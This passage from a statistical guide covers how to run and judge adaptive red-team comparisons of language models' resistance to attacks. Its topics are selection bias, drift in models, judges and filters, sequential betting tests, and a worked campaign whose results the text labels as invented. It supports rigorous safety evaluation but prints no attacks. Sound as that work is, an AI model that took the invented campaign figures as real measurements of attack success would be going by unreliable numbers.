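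The inverse-probability weighting described earlier can correct the bias from success-seeking allocation, but only if the evaluator chose attacks at random and recorded each attack's probability of being chosen. It therefore can't correct for a rule that always picks the current leader.

However, weighting increases variance. If an attack gets 90% of the attempts in one half of a run and 10% in the other, weighting nearly triples the variance of its estimated rate, even with a perfect prediction of its average rate. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) likewise warns that unbiased estimates after adaptive allocation can have large errors. Weighting also doesn't correct the bias from picking the highest rate afterwards.

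### A fresh sample for the chosen cells

The most reliable way to avoid selection bias is to choose the attack on one set of goals and measure it on another. Suppose the evaluator tries six attacks on 50 goals against models A and B, then runs the strongest attack on each model against 200 new goals. The search costs $2,400 and the confirmation $1,600. Running all six attacks on 200 goals against both models would cost $9,600 and would not remove the selection bias. The evaluator can still analyze the results in pairs if the new goals are the same for both models.

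The fresh rate is an unbiased estimate for the attack the evaluator chose, which may not be the strongest one. It therefore tends to underestimate the strongest attack's rate, while the highest rate observed in the search tends to overestimate it. A larger search reduces both errors. The claim should name the chosen attack, or describe the search and its budget.

An evaluator who can't afford a second sample can widen the intervals instead. If there is a 95% probability that all six intervals contain the true rates, the interval for whichever attack the evaluator chooses has at least that probability of containing its true rate. A Bonferroni correction makes each interval about 35% wider. The highest observed rate still overestimates that attack's true rate on average, but the wider interval accounts for this bias.

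| Situation | What to report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a planned look | Repeated interval | About 50% wider for early stops in the cannabis simulation |
| Stopped at any time | Confidence sequence | Wider than an interval for one planned analysis |
| A single figure after several looks | Median-unbiased estimate beside the ordinary one | Little precision, but no help after a stop at the first look |
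| Random allocation that changed with the results | Weighted estimate | Higher variance, and recorded probabilities |
| Cell chosen for its high or low rate | Fresh sample | New goals and attempts |

### How drift creates a false difference

All these corrections assume the true rates stay the same during the run. But a provider may update a hosted model or its safety filter, the judge may change, or the attack may improve. Even a change that affects every model equally can produce a false difference between them if the allocation shifts at the same time.

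Suppose A and B are equally resistant throughout. Halfway through the run, an update makes the judge more lenient, and the observed success rate against both models rises from 10% to 30%. The adaptive rule allocates more attempts to A before the update and more to B after it.

| Period | Attempts on A | Expected successes | Attempts on B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 150 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
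| After the update | 50 | 15 | 150 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 30 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The totals show a 10-point gap, and an ordinary test would declare a difference about 70% of the time. The size of the false gap is

change in the rate × difference in the share of attempts made after the change

or 20 points × (75% − 25%). Unequal numbers of attempts are harmless by themselves. If A had received three quarters of the attempts in both halves, both models would have averaged 20%.

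Clinical trials have the same problem when the kinds of patients who enroll change over time. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials of 100 patients in which the treatments were equally good and their success rate started at 30%. With equal allocation, the false positive rate stayed at its intended level even when the success rate rose by 24 points during the trial. Under Thompson sampling and another rule that strongly favored the leading treatment, false positives became substantial once the rise reached 8 points. The drift had almost no effect on a rule designed to preserve power or, in trials with three groups, on a rule that guaranteed the control group its equal share.

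No order of testing can correct for a change to only one model. If the provider of model A tightens its safety filter and the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, an average of 15% is not the rate for either version. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand to include the target's configuration, so the evaluator now has results for two different quantities.

### Preventing and detecting drift

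The first safeguard against drift is to hold constant everything the evaluator can control. The evaluator requests a dated version of each model and the judge, freezes the attack, and saves the settings and every response with its timestamp. A dated model name may not cover a filter that the provider runs separately, so even fixed versions need some checks for drift.

The second is to interleave the models. The evaluator puts the goals in random order and, for each goal, runs the attack against all the models at about the same time, in random order. A change in the judge or the attack then affects every model alike. Interleaving also keeps a test on discordant pairs valid, because each pair is equally likely to count against either model if the two are equally resistant at that moment. If the evaluator instead ran A on every goal before the judge's update and B on the same goals after it,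 about 79% of the discordant pairs would count against B, assuming independent results.

An adaptive design needs simultaneous controls for the same reason. When the evaluator adds attempts against B, some attempts against A should run in the same batch, and the analysis should compare the two within batches. In the example, the gap is zero both before and after the judge's update, so the average of the two gaps is also zero. The uneven split gives that average a third more variance than an equal split in each period would. If the evaluator adds a new safeguard halfway through a study, they should compare it only with results for the current safeguard from the same period.

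If the evaluator has already collected data with a random adaptive rule, a re-randomization test can protect against a false positive from drift that affects all models alike. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) explains the procedure. The evaluator keeps the observed results in order, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times, and counts how often the gap between models is at least as large as the one observed. The test can have less power than a standard one, particularly if the allocation probabilities varied a lot.

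Reference cells help to detect a change and locate its source:

- To check the judge, the evaluator has it score the same 200 stored responses with every batch. At seven cents per verdict, this costs $14 each time. More changed verdicts than usual point to an update.
- To check the attack, they run it against an open-weight model on their own machines, which no provider can update. If the judge hasn't changed, a shift in the success rate points to the attack.
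- To check a hosted model, they repeat a frozen attack on a fixed set of goals. If the other two references are stable, a shift points to the model or its filter.

Checks that need new attempts detect only large changes. Two batches of 50 attempts, treated as separate samples with success rates near 50%, have 80% power only for a shift of about 28 points. With 250 attempts before a suspected change and 250 after, the detectable shift is still about 12.5 points. A stable reference cell therefore doesn't rule out small shifts that could reverse a close comparison.

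### When to restart

The evaluator should decide before the first attempt what to do after each kind of change. If the judge changed, they can rescore all the stored responses with one version of it, which would cost about $330 for the example's 4,800 attempts. After rescoring, some comparisons that stopped early may no longer meet their stopping boundary, and the evaluator should continue them or report them as unresolved.

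If a hosted model or its filter changed, the evaluator should restart the affected cells and rerun the comparison models at the same time. The report can keep the old results, labeled with the old version. If an attack changed, the evaluator should restart it against every model, since running the new version against only some of them would give those models a harder test.

The decision to restart should depend on version records and reference cells, never on which model is ahead. If two models are equally resistant and the evaluator uses a minor update as a reason to restart whenever the first test finds no difference, two independent tests at 5% give a 9.75% chance of a false claim. If the plan allows one restart for reasons that might be disputed, testing each run at 2.5% keeps the total chance within 5%.

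## A complete protocol, worked through

The choice of design depends on the claim, and one campaign may need more than one design. For example, an evaluator can find the strongest attack by elimination and then use planned checks to compare two models under that attack.

| What the evaluator wants | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on a few comparisons, run in batches | Planned checks | Most power for the money when the schedule is firm |
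| Freedom to stop or extend at any moment | Betting test (e-process) | The error rate holds whenever testing stops |
| The strongest attack or the weakest model | Elimination, then a fresh sample | Money goes to the options that could still win |
| A full table of success rates | Fixed balanced grid | No bias from stopping early, and all cells can run at once |

The speed of the verdicts matters too. FDA's draft guideline on adaptive clinical trials, E20, says that an adaptive design may be a poor choice if patients enroll quickly but their outcomes take a long time to measure. A red-team run has the same problem if all the attempts finish overnight but people need a week to label them, because the evaluator has paid for every attempt before the first labels arrive.

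### What to write down before the first attempt

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model resists six attacks better than its predecessor. The new model costs $5 per attempt and the old one $3, as with models A and B in the running example. The evaluator has 300 goals and wants to stop each comparison as soon as the result is clear, so they choose a betting test. This is their plan:

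| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | Six, one per attack: the new model resists this attack better than the old one, on goals like those in the set, in one attempt of at most ten turns |
| Smallest difference that matters | 8 percentage points |
| Goals | 300, no two from the same template, in a random order drawn before the run |
| Judge | One dated judge model, with its error rates measured on both target models |
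| Error rate | Family-wise error rate of 5% over the six claims |
| Bet and boundary | Stake 40% of wealth on the old model being weaker, and declare a difference at a wealth of 6/0.05 = 120 |
| Futility rule (non-binding) | Stop if wealth falls to 0.1, or if 150 goals produce fewer than five discordant pairs |
| Allocation | Run every unfinished attack on the next ten goals, against both models at the same time. Don't move attempts from finished attacks to others |
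| Maximum budget | 300 goals per attack, or 3,600 attempts and $14,400 |
| Versions | Dated models, frozen attacks, saved settings, and a rule for restarting after an update |
| Final estimate | The observed gap, and a range for the old model's share of discordant pairs |
| Access to interim results | A script applies the rules and shows only "continue" or "stop" |

The evaluator bases the stake on the smallest difference that matters, here 8 points. If about a fifth of the goals are discordant, as the evaluator expects, that gap means the attack succeeds against only the old model on 14% of goals and against only the new one on 6%. The old model then accounts for 70% of the discordant pairs, and a 40% stake works best for that share.

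The boundary of 120 covers claims in only one direction, so an evaluator can't use this plan to declare that an attack works better against the new model. An evaluator who also wants to declare such regressions needs a mirrored bet for each attack and a boundary of 240. At a 70% share, reaching the higher boundary takes about eight more discordant pairs, or roughly 40 more goals per attack.

The evaluator also has to choose a range that agrees with the test. After *a* discordant pairs against the old model and *b* against the new one, the range contains every share m for which

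[0.7^a × 0.3^b] / [m^a × (1 − m)^b] < 120

At m = 50%, the left side equals the test's wealth, so the range excludes 50% exactly when the evaluator declares a difference. With at least 95% probability, all six ranges contain the true shares, however often the evaluator checks the results.

### What carries over from clinical trials

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and it still appears to be a draft as of early December 2026. FDA lists it as "Not for implementation". *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes ICH's June 2026 meeting without mentioning E20. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH adopted that guideline in November, but a search found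 no announcement of a final E20.

The draft's planning advice applies almost unchanged to model testing. Before the trial starts, researchers should fix the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule for each adaptation, and the method of analysis. They should also explain why they need an adaptive design and compare it with a fixed one. The draft advises against many complex adaptations in a trial meant to confirm a result, but allows more of them in exploratory trials because a separate trial will usually follow. The same division suits red teaming, with the search for a strong attack as the exploratory part.

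In an example from FDA's draft, researchers look at the estimated effect partway through a study, change the sample size in response, and analyze the result as if they had planned that size all along. This can more than double the type I error rate. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake by adding 200 goals because the gap looks promising and then ignoring that decision in the analysis.

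One remedy is to fix the weight of each stage in advance. If z₁ and z₂ are the test statistics from separate goals in the two stages, the combined statistic is

z = √w × z₁ + √(1 − w) × z₂

Suppose the evaluator plans two stages of 100 goals each, so w = 0.5. The first stage gives z₁ = 1.2, and the evaluator decides to run 300 goals in the second stage, which gives z₂ = 1.7. The combined statistic is 2.05, which is above 1.96. The test stays valid because z₂ follows the same distribution under the null hypothesis whatever the size of the second stage. However, the 300 new goals get only half the weight, although they make up three quarters of the data.

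The draft also calls for an estimate with little or no bias and an interval that accounts for the adaptations. Stopping early leaves less information about the trial's other outcomes, which for a drug mainly concern safety. In a red-team comparison, the other outcomes could be how serious the successful attacks were or which types of goal they achieved.

Interim results should stay hidden from the developer as well as from human attackers, because a developer who hears that the new model is doing badly may repair its filter during the campaign. The draft recommends that only an independent committee see these results. In a small campaign, a script can do most of the committee's work, but anyone who knows the stopping boundaries can still guess the result when an attack stops after 30 goals.

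In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), which collects responses to the draft, the drug industry federation EFPIA objects that researchers must keep justifying adaptive designs while fixed designs do not get the same scrutiny. A fixed trial can continue long after its result is clear, and EFPIA argues that in many cases the fixed design is the one that should need justifying. That argument is strong when red-team attempts cost several dollars each.

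The draft generally favors methods that let researchers depart from their planned rule, but EFPIA also points out that these methods may need such cautious analysis that the adaptive design loses its advantage. The betting test in the example has this weakness, and a simulation shows how much power it loses.

### Simulating the plan

A simulation checks both the design and the code by running the whole plan many times on made-up data for which the evaluator knows the true answer.

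1. Choose the scenarios. For each attack, set the share of goals on which it succeeds against both models, only the old one, only the new one, or neither. Shares of 16%, 14%, 6% and 64% give success rates of 30% and 22%. Include a scenario in which the models are equal under all six attacks, one in which every gap is 8 points, a mixture of large and small gaps, and one with very low success rates.
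2. Generate one campaign. Give each goal a difficulty that affects all six attacks, so that results on the same goal are correlated, then draw the results.
3. Run the real analysis code on these data, with the same batches, bets, boundaries and futility rules.
4. Record every claim, the number of attempts, the cost, the estimated gaps and whether each range contained the true share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times for each scenario.
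6. Calculate the share of campaigns with at least one false claim, the share of real differences declared, and the average and maximum cost.
7. Run a fixed design on the same simulated data for comparison.
8. Change the plan if necessary and repeat the simulation. Then save the plan, the code and the random seed, and start the real run.

FDA's draft suggests 100,000 or more repetitions for estimating the type I error rate, though fewer may be enough for estimating power. If the true error rate is 5%, the estimate has a margin of about ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and ±0.14 with 100,000.

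A normal approximation gives rough values to check the simulation against. The next table shows them for one attack when a fifth of the goals are discordant.

| True gap | Old model's share of discordant pairs | Chance of declaring a difference | Average goals | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.4% | 135 | $1,080 |
| 8 points | 70% | 60% | 220 | $1,760 |
| 12 points | 80% | 98% | 150 | $1,200 |
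| Fixed design, any gap | – | – | 300 | $2,400 |

If the models are equally resistant to all six attacks, the chance of at least one false claim is about 2.5%, half of what the plan allows. The betting test detects an 8-point gap only 60% of the time. A single test after all 300 goals, with the same correction for six claims, would detect it about 75% of the time. Raising the betting test's power to 80% would take roughly 430 goals per attack. The evaluator in the example has only 300 and accepts the lower power because the test will rarely miss a 12-point gap. If 8-point gaps mattered more, planned checks would be the better choice.

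The simulation should also include cases where the assumptions fail. Suppose the goals came in families of five, each built from one template, and every goal in a family gave the same result. Three discordant families in a row against the old model would raise wealth to 1.4¹⁵, or 156. If the models were equally resistant, the first three discordant families would do this one time in eight, but the plan allows a false claim at most one time in 120 in each comparison. The plan therefore forbids two goals from the same template.

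### The campaign

All the results in this campaign are invented. A limited search found no published comparison of several attacks on several models that stopped early under a valid rule and also corrected for the number of claims.

The script updates wealth in the order the goals were written, regardless of which attempts finish first. The table lists the discordant pairs against the old model first. It reports wealth at the goal where the comparison stopped, but the evaluator pays for the whole batch of ten.

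| Attack | Discordant pairs | Wealth | Stopped at goal | Goals paid for | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–7 | 126 | 121 | 130 | $1,040 | New model resists better |
| 2 | 15–0 | 156 | 23 | 30 | $240 | New model resists better |
| 3 | 19–3 | 129 | 88 | 90 | $720 | New model resists better |
| 4 | 1–0 | 1.4 | 150 | 150 | $1,200 | Unresolved: too few successes |
| 5 | 7–10 | 0.06 | 97 | 100 | $800 | Unresolved: stopped for futility |
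| 6 | 26–19 | 0.38 | 300 | 300 | $2,400 | Unresolved: out of goals |
| Total | | | | 800 | $6,400 | |

The campaign takes 1,600 attempts instead of 3,600 and saves $8,000, or 56%. Judging at seven cents per verdict adds $112 instead of $252. More than a quarter of the saving comes from attack 2, where the evaluator skips 270 goals.

The sequential design saves nothing on attack 6. The old model fails slightly more often throughout, so wealth never falls to 0.1, but the observed gap of 2.3 points is too small for wealth to reach 120. The range for the old model's share of discordant pairs runs from 32% to 81%. If 15% of goals are discordant, as in these data, that means anything from a 5-point advantage for the old model to a 9-point advantage for the new one. A fixed design would have cost the same $2,400 and also been inconclusive, since a 26–19 split is not significant even without a correction.

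Attack 1 shows how to handle results that arrive after wealth crosses the boundary. Wealth reaches 126 at goal 121, while the last nine goals of the batch are still running. Those nine add one discordant pair on each side, and wealth drops to 106. The claim still stands. In its draft, the FDA asks researchers to report both analyses in this situation. The gap is 14.9 points at the boundary and 13.8 points over all 130 goals. The range for the old model's share at the boundary runs from just over 50% to 95%, so the evidence that the new model is better is much firmer than the evidence for the size of the improvement.

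Under attack 4, neither model fails often enough for a comparison. The attack never succeeds against the new model in 150 attempts, which puts its true success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. The futility rule is non-binding, so if the developer needs an upper bound of 1%, the evaluator can run the other 150 goals for $1,200. If the attack still never succeeds against the new model, the bound falls to about 1%.

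Attack 5 succeeded slightly more often against the new model, but the plan contains no test for an increase. A developer worried about one should test for it on fresh goals, with a new plan.

Holm's procedure would not have added any claims. After three declared differences, it would have lowered the boundary for the other three attacks from 120 to 60, but none of them ever reached 60.

The fixed design would have measured the success rates better. Attack 2 succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts against the new model, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 22%, even without allowing for the early stop. The same observed rate over 300 attempts would narrow that range to about 4% to 10%. If the developer plans to publish the rate, the evaluator should use some of the saving to measure it on a fresh sample of goals.

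The adaptive campaign is also faster if machines are scarce. With 40 machines and ten minutes per attempt, it takes just under nine hours, compared with 15 for the fixed design. With enough machines to run all 3,600 attempts at once, the fixed design would take ten minutes, but the adaptive one would still take five hours, because attack 6 needs 30 batches run one after another.

### Judging someone else's comparison

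A reader who meets an adaptive comparison in a paper or a model's safety report can check the following points.

- Look for a plan with a date before the first attempt, and for a list of departures from it. Without one, the reader can't tell whether the evaluator chose the stopping rule after seeing the results.
- Check that the claim names the goals, the number of tries, the attacker's budget and the definition of success, and that these are the same for both models.
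- Match the intervals to the stopping rule. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) openly states that its stopping time depended on the data and that its intervals are nominal, meaning that they don't allow for this. A reader should treat such intervals as too optimistic. Many papers don't mention the problem at all.
- Count the comparisons, including those that stopped for futility or never reached a verdict.
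- See whether the evaluator tested both models on the same goals during the same period, with fixed versions. Ling and colleagues add that the judge, prompts, decoding settings and agent software should stay the same when someone replaces a full evaluation with a shorter one.
- Ask for the judge's error rates on each model.
- Treat a success rate from a comparison that stopped early, or from an attack picked as the strongest, as probably too high unless the evaluator corrected it or used a fresh sample.
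- Read "no difference found" as unresolved unless the evaluator set an equivalence margin in advance and the interval lies inside it.
- Find out what the claimed saving refers to. Ling and colleagues recommend reporting test items, model calls, judge calls, human review and elapsed time separately, because a method can save one and increase another. The fixed design used for comparison should also be one that a sensible evaluator would have run.
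- Check whether the log is complete enough to repeat every decision. It should contain the order of the goals, each verdict with its time, each bet or boundary, and any random seed. With that log, a reader can rerun the stopping rule and confirm that each comparison ended where the report says it did.
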